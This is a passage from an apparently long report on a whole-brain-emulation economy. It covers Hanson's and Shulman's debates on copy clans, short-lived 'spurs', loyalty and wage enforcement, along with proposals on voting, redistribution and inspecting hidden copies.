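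A clan could slow this drift on purpose. In *Help Me Imagine*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson pictures groups of people who have been copied along with their spouses and workmates. Each group could learn from the others, such as by asking how many of the copied couples are still together and what they fight about. These lessons are more useful if the groups stay similar, so they might coordinate changes at work, the films they see and even their dinners. They would still want some differences, because a group can't learn anything from an exact duplicate of itself.

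Hanson also expects clans to manage how their members feel about each other. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson says that emulations who make a plan and then split up to carry it out tend to feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree come to see themselves as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and focus more on the early memories all members share than on recent opinions. Hanson adds in his chapter summaries that clans bond better if their members avoid meeting directly. This kind of unity might be enough for members to buy insurance together, but it seems less likely to survive a decision that leads to some members' deaths.

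### Death or a forgotten afternoon

Spurs, copies that last an hour or two, do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, so a clan's unity depends partly on how a copy views its own ending. On this question, Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday, while continuity means overlapping chains of strong links, which can join a woman of eighty to herself at five even if she no longer remembers that part of her life.

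Suppose a plumber splits at nine and one of the copies ends at eleven. The surviving copy still has everything both had at nine, so only two hours of experience are lost. Connectedness comes in degrees, so the loss grows with time apart. After two hours it resembles forgetting an afternoon, and after twenty years it is close to an ordinary death. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person from the start would call both cases death. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, though he is unsure whether the feeling of being the same person would fade gradually or break at some point.

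Philosophers are divided on personal identity. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 44 percent accept or lean towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19 percent towards a biological view, on which a person is a living organism, and 15 percent towards the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and mind. For a teletransporter that remakes a person out of new matter, 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent death. For a digital emulation that replaces the brain, 27 percent chose survival and 54 percent death. Shulman reported that survival had slightly more support than death in the teletransporter case in 2009, but the two surveys covered different groups, so opinion may not have changed.

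None of these questions quite matches a spur's situation. Someone who uses the teletransporter has a successor who remembers the whole journey, but nobody will ever remember the spur's two hours, so a person could accept teletransportation and still refuse to be a spur.

The views of the average philosopher may not matter much, because the first scans would destroy the brain. Apart from the dying, most volunteers would presumably expect to survive the scan or not much care whether they did. Employers would then favour those volunteers who also make willing spurs. A harder problem is that someone can agree to an ending hours ahead and feel differently minutes before it.

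Shulman notes that a copy needn't hold Parfit's view to accept its own end. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Even a selfish original has a reason to make her copies generous to each other. If Ana cares equally about two future copies, she would want each to give up $1 whenever the other would gain $2, so she would want to train them to do this before they split.

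### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that such groups would dominate an unregulated emulation economy, because willingness to be deleted is extremely useful.

Copying allows a clan to use workers only at their best. The clan saves a worker's state regularly, finds the moment when she was most productive, and starts a copy from that moment for each short task. When the task is done, the copy ends and a fresh one takes over the hardware. Suppose a programmer does 10 units of work in her best hour but only 40 in a whole day, including rest and sleep. She averages about 1.7 units per hour of hardware time. Copies started at the beginning of her best hour would do 10, six times as much. For a longer job, the clan could save a new state once she had learned what the job required,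 then use copies of that.

A clan can also repeat its training trials on a huge scale by copying the best result each time and deleting the rest. It could test changes to the software in the same way, though Shulman expects most of these to leave the subject impaired or mentally ill. If each round raised productivity by 6.5 percent, roughly the lead of the best of 1,000 trainees in the earlier example, ten rounds would nearly double it. The real gain would be smaller, because some of each winner's lead would be luck in the test. Methods that suit only one person's quirks would give that person's clan an advantage rivals couldn't use.

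Finally, the clan keeps its copies' values fixed by deleting and replacing them before experience can change their loyalties. It first examines one saved state through psychological tests, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software, then runs many copies of that state.

Shulman argues that even a modest advantage would be decisive in a Malthusian market. If an ordinary emulation earns $1,000 on a computer that rents for $1,000, a superorganism that gets 10 percent more work out of the same computer can pay almost $1,100 to rent it. Once it bids the rent above $1,000, the ordinary emulation can't afford the hardware. A superorganism could also profit from its improvements by limiting its own numbers. Most inventors of a better worker would need patents to stop others from copying it until its pay fell to the cost of running it, but a loyal clan could choose not to make that many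 copies.

The same willingness would matter in war. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, but only by suffering a retaliation that kills 90 percent of the attacker's people. Ordinary individuals would consider this a catastrophe, while a superorganism would treat it as routine deletion and rebuilding. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, it would recover its numbers in a little over three months.

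Shulman also thinks such loyalty could help superorganisms that distrust each other cooperate. Two of them could send joint teams of inspectors through each other's territory, then return the inspectors to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. Such arrangements could grow into a singleton, which might stop the competition that he and Bostrom fear, or might permanently impose bad values. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations very carefully.

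### Hanson's reply

In his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that property, contracts and trade would secure most of these gains more easily than loyalty would. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land starved, and more efficient farmers replaced them, although none of them belonged to a superorganism. Emulations could do better, because a copy can agree to the terms of its life before that life begins, including that it ends when the money runs out. Selection would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but this requires far less than devotion to a clan. An emulation economy would also need property rights to stop clans from robbing or enslaving each other, and Hanson thinks it would then be easy to apply those rights between copies in the same clan.

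He argues that resets would slow innovation. Suppose three copies of a lawyer each spend five years on a different speciality: shipping, tax or patents. Nobody knows how to merge them into one mind with all three specialities. If the clan keeps resetting every copy to a single all-round lawyer who is 10 percent worse at each job than the specialist, it loses the specialists' edge in the example above.

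Shulman's clan could save a trusted state for each speciality, but it would have to test each one. If testing a state costs $1 million, that is $1 per copy in a job with a million copies and $10,000 per copy in a job with a hundred. Resets would therefore suit mass occupations much better than rare ones. Hanson concedes something similar in a note at the end of his post. He says that where it is profitable to staff a range of tasks with copies of one intensely trained emulation, those copies will agree more easily on values and coordinate a bit better.

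Hanson doubts that this cooperation would extend much further. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a family or a species, and within a firm than within a nation. He also notes that people can share values perfectly and still coordinate badly. A thousand copies who all want to help a client in trouble might all go to her at once, or might all assume that another copy has gone. They need a dispatcher who receives accurate reports. Shared values give the copies one less reason to lie in those reports, but they must still gather the information.

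Hanson also doesn't think human minds could be made more loyal without some loss. Genetic and cultural evolution have already fitted people to work in loyal teams, so a further push might reduce something else, such as mental agility. If a clan staged tests of loyalty, it would find it hard to tell loyalty from caution. In Hanson's book, emulations agree to be placed at times in simulations they can't tell from reality, and those who find themselves in unusual situations suspect a simulation and behave especially well. The clan might not need to tell the two apart while the caution lasted.

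Hanson and Shulman disagree less about short tasks than they seem to. Shulman's definition of a superorganism covers any willingness to be deleted for the group's sake, whatever the motive, and Hanson's plumber already sends out a thousand fresh copies of himself each day. To outbid Hanson's clans, superorganisms would need an advantage in areas that contracts cover badly, such as experiments that ruin most of their subjects, restraint in copying, and war. The size of that advantage depends on how many able people would accept deletion after years of separate life, and on how much skill the resets would waste. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of the population, and Hanson that contracts would do nearly as well, but both conclusions seem too confident because nobody has evidence on either question.

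### The clan surplus

Pay is a good test of these claims because a single member can undercut the clan. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson assumes that each clan negotiates wages as a unit, so the best clan can charge for its lead over the second-best. This gives it a clan surplus, meaning earnings above the cost of running its members. He calculates that if the top two clans cooperated, so that each charged for its lead over the third-best, members of the best clan could take 30 extra minutes of leisure a day instead of 20, and members of the second-best could take 10 instead of none.

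Hanson described the necessary contract in the discussion of that post on Overcoming Bias. The clan pays for a worker's training and marketing in return for a fraction of the wages. When a job opens, a member may make a copy to fill it only if the copy will pay that fraction, so no member can agree to work for exactly subsistence wages. Clans without such contracts can't cover their fixed costs and go bankrupt.

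One commenter objected that no contract enforces itself. The commenter argued that owners will rent any available hardware to the highest bidder, and that many copies would hand over everything they earn to avoid death. A worker who earns more than her hardware costs will therefore lose her place to a copy of herself who asks for one cent less, and a single such copy can eliminate the margin for the whole clan. The clan can hardly threaten a copy that is about to end anyway, and it would be odd to pay for hardware to punish her.

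Suppose each accountant in a clan costs $1,000 a year to run, and no rival can do the same work for less than $1,100. The clan forbids its members to accept less than $1,100 and takes the extra $100. Employers want 1,000 accountants at that price, but the clan has 1,001. The last one can accept being shut down, or she can offer to work for $1,050, pay the $1,000 for her own hardware and keep $50.

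Let G be the value to her of the extra year and the $50, and R the value of whatever she gets for obeying. The clan has a probability p of stopping her if she defects. If it does, she forfeits R and suffers a further loss, L. She obeys when

R ≥ (1 − p)G − pL

so the clan's chance of stopping her must be at least

p = (G − R) ÷ (G + L)

If G is $500, the clan needs these chances:

| What she gains by obeying or risks by defecting | R | L | Chance needed |
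|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | 100% |
| A penalty | $0 | $500 | 50% |
| Retirement | $300 | $0 | 40% |
| Retirement and a penalty | $300 | $500 | 20% |
| Retirement and satisfaction from loyalty | $500 | $0 | 0% |

The top row shows the commenter's case, in which only perfect enforcement works. A penalty helps if she cares about something that will outlast her, such as money that the clan holds for her husband. Retirement also helps and is cheaper, since running her at a hundredth of normal speed costs only $10 a year. But a clan couldn't offer this to spurs. A plumber who made 1,000 two-hour spurs a day would have 365,000 retirees after a year. Running them would cost $3.65 million a year, compared with about $83,000 for the hardware for the spurs' work. Spurs would have to accept being stored as inactive files, or think of their end as forgetting.

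Even one defector could cost the clan its $100,000 a year, because an employer could copy the defector a thousand times, and those copies would undercut each other until pay fell to $1,000. In a clan of a million, if each member had an independent one-in-a-million chance of defecting successfully, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63 percent. But copies' decisions aren't independent, because terms that satisfy one will satisfy nearly all of them. If the terms drive one to defect, thousands may leave in the same week.

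The clan would do better to enforce its contract against employers, who have something to lose. A firm with 1,000 accountants saves up to $100,000 a year by using unlicensed copies. If inspectors catch one such firm in ten each year, a fine of $1 million cancels the gain on average. The clan would also need hardware owners to refuse unlicensed copies, and security good enough to stop a clever copy from escaping. Hanson's book describes some tools for this, including reliable identity checks, surveillance, and archived copies that can reveal what someone knew and intended. Shulman is more doubtful about relying on the law, because labour would cost businesses much more than software does today, making piracy more tempting.

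Hanson's point about bankruptcy explains which clans would survive if some could enforce their contracts, but not how any clan would enforce them. If none could, employers might pay for training themselves, or rely on skills that people had before their scans. There would be less training and almost no surplus, but there could still be a billion copies of one accountant. With good courts, Hanson's clans could probably keep a modest margin. Beyond the reach of the courts, only a loyal clan could keep one, which would give Shulman's superorganisms an advantage there.

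### Who would spend it

A clan that keeps its surplus still has to decide who gets it. Hanson treats it as time off for the workers, but a participant in another exchange in the same discussion objected that if the contract sends part of each wage to the clan, whoever controls the clan can spend the money on something else. Hanson replied that he was calculating what clans could afford, and agreed that it isn't obvious what they would buy. He added that because clan members are so similar, a clan is a best case for an organisation that its members can control.

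The commenter gave an example in which similarity wouldn't help copies act as one. A new technology arrives, and the cheapest way for the clan to learn it is to train one member, switch off all the others and make new copies of the trained member. Members with an ordinary wish to live would vote this down if they had equal power. So the most efficient clans might be those where a few members decide for the rest.

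A clan could have a lot of money to spend even if each worker's margin is tiny. A clan of a billion that keeps $30 a year from each member has $30 billion a year. Shared equally, that would buy everyone a slightly shorter workday, but if ten copies controlled it, they would have $3 billion each. Although those ten began with the same values as the rest of the clan, those values may include a desire to be rich, so they might keep the money for themselves.

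Human clans give some reason to doubt that copies would act as one. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* compares Chinese counties with strong and weak clan ties. Places with strong clans lost much less livestock when the state made farmers surrender their animals to collectives in 1955–56, but more people died there in the Great Famine of 1959–61. The paper reconciles these results by suggesting that elites use kinship to keep control. Copies are far more alike than cousins, but a copy in charge of the clan's money and a copy facing deletion are in very different positions.

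Caplan sees no reason for emulations owned by humans to form clans, so whether a clan would act as one is hardly a question for him. If humans owned emulations, the surplus would go to the owner of the file. The owner would still have to stop copies from escaping and competitors from stealing them, so much of the enforcement problem would remain.

### Clans as banks, insurers and unions

Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even an identical twin. In his book, clans have roles in finance, liability and politics, and they also negotiate wages and make purchases on their members' behalf. They buy stakes in the firms that employ their members, which helps clan and firm trust each other. They pay for young members to do impressive things that many older copies can later boast about. A clan might also coach its members through a voice in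 their heads, using statistics about what happened to similar copies in similar situations.

Covering members' liability is perhaps the most natural of these roles for a clan. A spur that ruins a client's accounts and ends an hour later can't pay damages, so few clients would hire one unless somebody else agreed to pay them. If one copy in a million causes $1 million of damage, the clan can cover the risk for $1 a copy. It would then have good reason to monitor its members, which would also help it catch those who work for less than the clan's wage.

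A clan that lends to a member knows her unusually well and can compare her with thousands of others who started out the same. *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), a study of cooperation in China and Europe over the last millennium, argues that moral commitment within a group makes agreements easier to enforce. But strong clans may leave outside lenders with less business. Chen, Ma and Sinclair (2021), in *Banking on the Confucian Clan*, found that Chinese regions with historically stronger clans set up significantly fewer modern banks in the four decades after the country's first one. If emulation clans had the same effect, a newly scanned person without a clan might find it hard to borrow money for her first copies.

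Membership could also be worth more than the money. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes clans that accumulate remedies, teaching methods and advice suited to one kind of person. Much of this is built into the way the clan lives, so someone who left couldn't take it all with them, which the essay describes as an enormous deterrent to defection. The deterrent would be weaker for emulations, because a defector would keep all her skills. She would lose the clan's records and its backups of her younger self, but a copy who expects to end that night would have little use for either.

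### The worry about nepotism

Employers would have reason to keep clans from cooperating too well. If a firm's finance director is a copy of John, he may prefer another John as auditor, and the auditor may be slow to report him. Hanson thinks this would be a worse problem for emulations than family nepotism is for people now, and that firms would need strong rules against it. He also expects emulations to rely less on professional experts, because clan loyalties could distort the experts' advice.

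Noe (2015) studies a similar problem in a mathematical model of family firms, in which relatives care about each other's gains according to how closely they are related. Closer kinship always makes monitoring less effective. When the firm sets managers' pay to align their incentives, closer kinship also encourages nepotistic hiring but raises net efficiency. When the labour market sets their pay, kinship lowers efficiency but doesn't lead to nepotism. In such models, full siblings give each other's gains half the weight of their own. Copies would presumably give them equal weight, in which case a John would see another John's theft from the firm as no worse than his own.

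Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that farming societies relied heavily on family clans, which encouraged cooperation but discouraged people from moving to cities, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. Industry needed people to do all three, so industrial societies suppressed clans, giving up some cooperation for flexibility. He expects emulation firms and cities to make the same trade and avoid depending heavily on any one clan. Firms would lose little by doing so unless the best clan was far ahead of its rivals.

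Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams of emulations, which would weaken clans further. Members of such a team would start together, socialise mostly with each other, and retire or end together. Hanson thinks most emulations would feel secure enough in their clan to focus on identifying with their job and team. A John who has worked beside the same Mary for fifty years may care more about her than about a billion Johns he has never met, and joining a clan strike for higher pay would mean letting her down.

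## What the copied majority would own, and whether law could limit copying

A John who refuses to join a strike still has his wage, but he spends most of it on staying switched on. Suppose he earns $1,100 a year and costs $1,000 to run. Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so John might pay $450 for hardware, $450 for energy and cooling, and $100 for space and communication. If his clan takes $70 for training and his lenders take $10, he saves $20. A billion Johns would earn $1.1 trillion a year and save $20 billion of it.

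### Who collects John's rent

Of the $450 that the owner of John's computer receives, seven eighths only makes up for the computer's loss of value, based on the earlier figures for falling chip prices. The remaining $56 or so is profit. That is nearly three times what John saves, and the owners of the power station and the land profit from him too. Humans own all of these at the start of Hanson's scenario, so they earn something from every copy. This is how wages could make up a larger share of world income, as Hanson expects, without making the workers rich.

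A clan could keep more of the money by buying the computers its members run on. John's clan collects $70 billion a year in dues. If training costs $50 billion, the clan can spend the other $20 billion on hardware and collect the rent on it. Clans would therefore build up capital mainly by pooling small dues, and only if they could make their members pay them.

### Rich owners and shrinking lineages

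Hanson argued in 1994 that most people who never uploaded could still gain, provided they owned a little of everything, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and uploads spent enough of their wages repaying those loans. Investment income would then grow by more than wages fell. Such people could stop working and keep getting richer, or they could upload, refuse to be copied and live more or less forever. But he told them to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage".

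Humans can get richer while their share of total wealth falls, because they spend some of what they earn. Suppose total wealth doubles every month, in line with Hanson's working figure for the economy, and humans start with all of it. They earn 100 percent a month but spend a tenth of that, so their wealth grows 90 percent a month. After a year they are about 2,200 times richer and own 54 percent of the total. After two years they are almost five million times richer and own 29 percent. On these figures, Caplan's prediction that humans would keep most of the wealth holds for about thirteen months.

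People who own little would need to start above a sharp threshold to live off their investments. Someone who needs $20,000 a year spends $1,667 a month. At a return of 100 percent a month, a person who starts with $2,000 can pay her bills and have about $1.4 million after a year, while a person who starts with $1,000 runs out in the second month. Slower growth raises the threshold, to $100,000 at 20 percent a year and $400,000 at 5 percent. So if Caplan is right that the economy could never double monthly, many more people would need help, though they might also have longer to save. These figures assume that emulations don't push up the price of the land and energy that humans need.

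Savings also have to be in the right assets. A family whose only wealth is a house far from any emulation city might miss the boom entirely. Hanson criticised tax laws that encourage people to put too much into property, and he suggested letting workers swap fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. But whoever buys those fractions loses when wages collapse, so their price would fall as soon as investors thought emulations were coming. The scheme would therefore mostly help people who joined long before they felt any need to. Hanson expected that some people wouldn't diversify and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

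This all depends on emulations respecting human property. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls Hanson too optimistic and predicts that clever uploads would find a way to take all the income, though it doesn't explain how. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. In 1994 he argued that short people don't rise up and kill the tall because they live among tall people, have tall friends, and know that some other group might be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and trade within the same institutions as everyone else, and thought it unwise to treat them as property or to tax them especially heavily.

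Caplan is more worried. At Econlib, he argues that if emulations are psychologically human, even a small risk of conflict in each generation adds up quickly. At a thousand times human speed, a generation of 25 subjective years lasts about nine days. If each generation carries a 0.1 percent risk, the chance of at least one conflict is about 8 percent over a two-year era and 63 percent over 25 calendar years. Caplan also expects the risk to grow as emulations develop a separate identity. Emulations retire too, however, which works in the humans' favour. A law that let workers seize idle wealth would also threaten a retired John running slowly on his savings, unless it applied only to humans.

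### Who would count as poor

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson paid far too little attention to inequality. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied on a mailing list in March 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, and Hanson repeatedly asked him which poor he meant.

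An invented example shows why Hanson thought this mattered.

| | Members | Savings each | Total savings | Yearly cost of living | How long savings last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's clan | 1 billion | $200 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 10 weeks |
| Mary's clan | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 million | $1,000 | 2 years |
| One human | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 6 months |

A government that taxed the richest clan to help the poorest would take from people with $200 and give to people with $2,000. Hanson likewise writes in his book that redistribution between families would move money from poor individuals to rich ones. The human has five times as much money as a Mary but would run out sooner.

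Hanson also considered the minds who would exist only if the law allowed more copying, since they have nothing at all. He tentatively thought that they should count for something and that copies would soon differ enough to count as separate people. He gave less weight to the high living costs of humans who could upload but chose not to. Hughes thought he could favor a roughly equal society without settling any of this, but he conceded that it was "a really serious problem" whether a clan was one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones.

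Hughes supported a guaranteed basic income, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying could quickly undermine one. Suppose a government has $200 billion a year, enough to give 10 million humans $20,000 each. If emulations also qualify, a copy that costs $1,000 a year to run can live on any stipend above that amount. Clans keep copying until 200 million recipients share the money, and each human then gets $1,000. If the government instead spent the money to support the most years of life, humans would do even worse, because $20,000 supports either one human or twenty emulations for a year.

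Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine. They think governments would then restrict births, perhaps by rationing permits or by making parents post a bond to cover the child's needs, and that similar rules for digital minds could therefore be fair. But if the bond had to cover an emulation's whole expected life, a copy that was going to end in two hours would need almost no bond, so the rule would push clans towards making spurs.

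In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the money going to whoever lost out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. But his own wage argument suggests that employers and their customers would bear most of the burden. If a tax adds $100 to the $1,000 cost of a copy, clans make fewer copies until pay rises by $100, and the copies they do make live as well as before. If employers hire 2 percent fewer workers for each 1 percent rise in pay, a billion copies become about 830 million, and the tax raises $83 billion. That would give 10 million humans about $8,300 each. Copies already running when the tax began might do worse, since those who couldn't pay it would lose their hardware.

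Shulman and Bostrom also think that humans and digital minds could both get nearly everything they want. If digital minds made the world rich enough, humans could flourish on 0.01 percent of its resources, and the digital minds would lose almost nothing by giving that up. Such a bargain would be hard to keep if digital minds had nearly all the votes.

### One em, one vote

Votes would be very cheap if every running emulation had one. Running a John at a hundredth of his working speed costs $10 a year, or about 3 cents a day, so his clan could add a million voters for election day for about $27,000. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate their production. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of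 democracy in an em world, observed that democracy already gives the powerful a reason to shape what voters want. Copying would let them choose a voter who already agreed with them and make more.

Hanson thinks it would be feasible to weight votes by speed instead. A John running at a hundredth of normal speed would have a hundredth of a vote, so his clan would gain nothing by dividing its hardware among many slow voters. But the clan could still gain votes by buying more hardware. A human would have a thousandth of a typical emulation's vote. Hanson accepts that the system needs intrusive monitoring, because emulations can change speed and a clan might otherwise speed everyone up just for the count.

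Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share her vote with them. Hughes wonders about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, like the US Senate and House. These rules would give very different results in the city from the start of this report, where 900 copies of one accountant live with 100 retired humans.

| Voting rule | The copies' share of the vote |
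|---|---|
| One vote each | 90% |
| Votes weighted by speed (copies at 1,000 times human speed) | 99.99% |
| Copies share one vote | 1% |
| Hughes's two chambers | 90% in one, 1% in the other |

Sharing one vote among all copies of a person removes the reward for copying, but it disadvantages copies who have grown apart. If a billion Johns shared a vote, one who had disagreed with the others for forty years would still have only a billionth of it. With separate chambers for copies and humans, neither group could pass a law the other opposed, so the laws in force at the start would tend to survive. If those laws protected property and set no minimum wage, humans would keep their wealth and the copies would stay poor.

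More recent proposals concern artificial minds generally. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft* (2026) imagines a tycoon who duplicates himself a million times, just in time to register for an election. Schwitzgebel considers making duplicates wait seven years to vote, as immigrants often wait for citizenship, but thinks this would only postpone the chaos. For emulations, such a law would also have to specify calendar years or subjective years. Seven calendar years would outlast Hanson's whole era, while a typical emulation would live through seven subjective years in two and a half days. Letting each mind duplicate itself once a year would still allow a thousandfold increase in a decade. Schwitzgebel's more drastic option is to impose humanlike costs and delays on reproduction, which would rule out most of what makes emulations profitable.

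In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers giving minds that may or may not be persons a fraction of a vote, such as 15 percent, and perhaps holding a lottery for the right to reproduce. He notes that large numbers of them could still sway elections. If their population doubled every month, cutting each vote to 15 percent would delay their majority by less than three months.

Bryson (2026) argues in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that no artefact should have legal personhood. This would stop copies from voting, but also from owning anything or suing anyone. Bryson's reason is that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, but Hanson's scenario begins with people building one.

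Even if everyone agreed on how to count votes, clans could make politics unstable. In Hanson's view, their shifting coalitions would bring high costs from lobbying and policy changes. Suppose ten equal clans vote on how to divide a budget. Six of them take it all, with about 17 percent each. The four losers can then offer two of the winners 20 percent each and keep 15 percent apiece, which makes all six better off. The next set of losers can do the same. Human voters can form such coalitions too, but ten clan leaders could negotiate one much faster. Hanson thinks emulations might try many policies to curb this kind of politics.

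### Hughes's laws and Hanson's objection

Hughes thought the law could protect uploads much as it had ended serfdom and company towns. Even if drugs let everyone work around the clock, a government could limit the working week to 50 hours. It could ban drugs and chips that made workers loyal, and require uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their processing time on unpaid pursuits of their own. He would also limit copying. If the economy started doubling every couple of weeks, he wanted strong regulation to slow it.

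Hanson replied that the only way to keep uploads' pay far above the cost of making them was to prevent the vast majority from existing. That would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". Hughes agreed that labour laws would mean fewer uploads. He compared these laws to those that sent children to school instead of the fields, which gave parents less economic reason to have children. He could accept fewer uploads because he thought only existing people have rights. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, so preventing vast numbers of them had to count against high wages, though it need not be decisive.

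Hanson's objection is much stronger against high pay than against shorter hours. If employers again cut hiring by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in pay, a tenfold rise would eliminate 99 percent of the jobs. Hughes's 30 percent rule would raise the cost of an hour's work by about 43 percent. Employers would buy half as many hours, but because each upload worked less, the number of uploads would fall by only about 30 percent. Many people would probably accept that reduction to give every worker some free time.

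Spurs would make such laws difficult to write. A 50-hour limit on the working week would never affect the plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning, because no copy works more than two hours a day. Yet together his copies do almost nothing but work. To cover him, the law would have to add up the whole clan's hours, treating it as one worker. Hughes wasn't sure that a clan should count as one person.

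Hanson also doubted that regulation could raise upload wages more than about tenfold, say from $1 a year to $10, because the higher the legal wage, the more people would gain by evading it. Hughes answered that people already evade tax and labour laws, and that the solution is a more effective state. He admitted that he broke the speed limit every day but had received only two tickets in ten years. If trackers in cars made enforcement cheap, he said, voters could decide whether they wanted that limit. He hoped for a similar public debate about uploads.

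Hanson then described an upload who needs 10,000 workers, in a world where hardware for each upload costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million. Running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload, or know how many people it takes to make each product. The rules would also have to be global to prevent "free wage zones", and Hughes agreed with Hanson on this point.

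In his closing statement, Hanson said that he was not a libertarian and did not oppose redistribution. He had only studied a lightly regulated case first, as economists usually do. He wanted policies to fit particular situations and thought it hard to guess what people would find unfair in a world of clans. He pointed out that people today worry much more about income gaps between families in one country than about the larger gaps between countries, and that they seem to mind inequality in sport or sex much less.

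Hughes accepted that Hanson had meant the essay as a forecast but was still sceptical, because it passed over so many ways democracies might intervene. He thought most people would ban uploading if they believed it led to such a future, so futurists should also propose policies that would lead to a better one. He recommended Bostrom's essay as a more careful response, though he doubted the public would welcome every form of singleton. The novelist David Brin, whom the journal invited to comment, mostly agreed with Hanson that the harsh case should be studied first. But he wanted owners of the computers to consider changing the rules, perhaps by taxing rapid copying so that uploads would invest in a few descendants instead of many.

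The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that high pay would mean far fewer uploads and that only worldwide rules could secure it. They disagreed about whether high pay was worth the sacrifice.

### Finding hidden copies

Hanson's tenfold limit is a guess about policing. If inspectors catch one illegal employer in ten each year and can recover at most $1 million from each, cheating is profitable whenever it saves more than $100,000. For the employer with 10,000 copies at $1 each, the highest enforceable wage is therefore $11. If inspectors caught half of all illegal employers, it would be $51.

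A small hidden copying operation would be very hard to find. In his 1994 essay, Hanson estimated that a tiny upload running at about 260 times human speed might use 16 watts. If power falls in proportion to speed, 10,000 uploads at human speed would use about 600 watts, less than many toasters. However, hidden copies would lower wages across the economy only if they did a large share of the world's work, which would require a large share of its computing power. Regulators could miss thousands of small violations and still keep wages up, as long as they found the large ones.

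Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers, partly because an owner could otherwise imprison or abuse minds in secret. They suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would search a machine, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that owners could check how it worked. But they warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Hanson also describes the surveillance needed for a global limit on copying as hard to manage.

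Limits on votes and stipends would be easier to enforce than limits on copying, because an illegal copy could work in secret but would have to come forward to register as a voter or claim a stipend. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might be given less political power than other minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. This would penalise the copies for something their maker did, but it wouldn't require anyone to search private computers.

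A government that couldn't stop the theft of processor time could hardly limit copying, because a clan could run its extra members on other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights over processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves could easily take it. But good security would make inspection harder, because a computer that keeps out thieves also keeps out inspectors unless the law gives them access.

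Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In 1994, Hanson also argued against delay. Hughes wanted to slow the transition down, which is compatible with an early start, since a government could welcome the first emulations early and still restrict how fast anyone copied them.

### Countries that allow copying

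In 1994 Hanson expected that banning uploads in some countries would only delay them, because another country would develop them unless a world government or a strong treaty prevented it. Shulman adds that if unrestricted copying makes an economy grow faster, a country that allows it could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their own limits to keep up. If they didn't, the permissive country could spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

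How soon this would happen depends on the difference in growth. Suppose the countries that limit copying have 99 percent of the world economy and double their output every two months, while a permissive country has 1 percent and doubles every month. The permissive country would overtake the others combined in a little over thirteen months. In Hanson's growth model, output doubles in about 18 months with machine workers and about 16 years without them. At those rates, overtaking would take about eleven years. The other countries could slow it down by refusing to sell it chips and generators, which would hurt most early on, when it had few factories of its own. A mild limit that slowed growth only slightly would be easier to sustain than one that raised wages tenfold.

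Shulman's joint inspection teams could help enforce a treaty on copying. Each member could warn the world if another country cheated, but only in short, public messages, so that no one could pass on secrets in code. If copying were cheap, there could be an inspector for every other resident. Shulman notes that the same methods could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

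Countries would also have to trust the inspectors' software. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the country with weaker programmers should write the enforcement program and the one with stronger programmers should check it. That makes it harder for the more skilled country to hide a trick in the code, but it works only if the less skilled one can write a good enough program. Governments would need to settle all this early, because if economies doubled every month, Hanson's era would be over before they could finish a treaty that took two years to negotiate.

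## If artificial intelligence arrives before brain emulation

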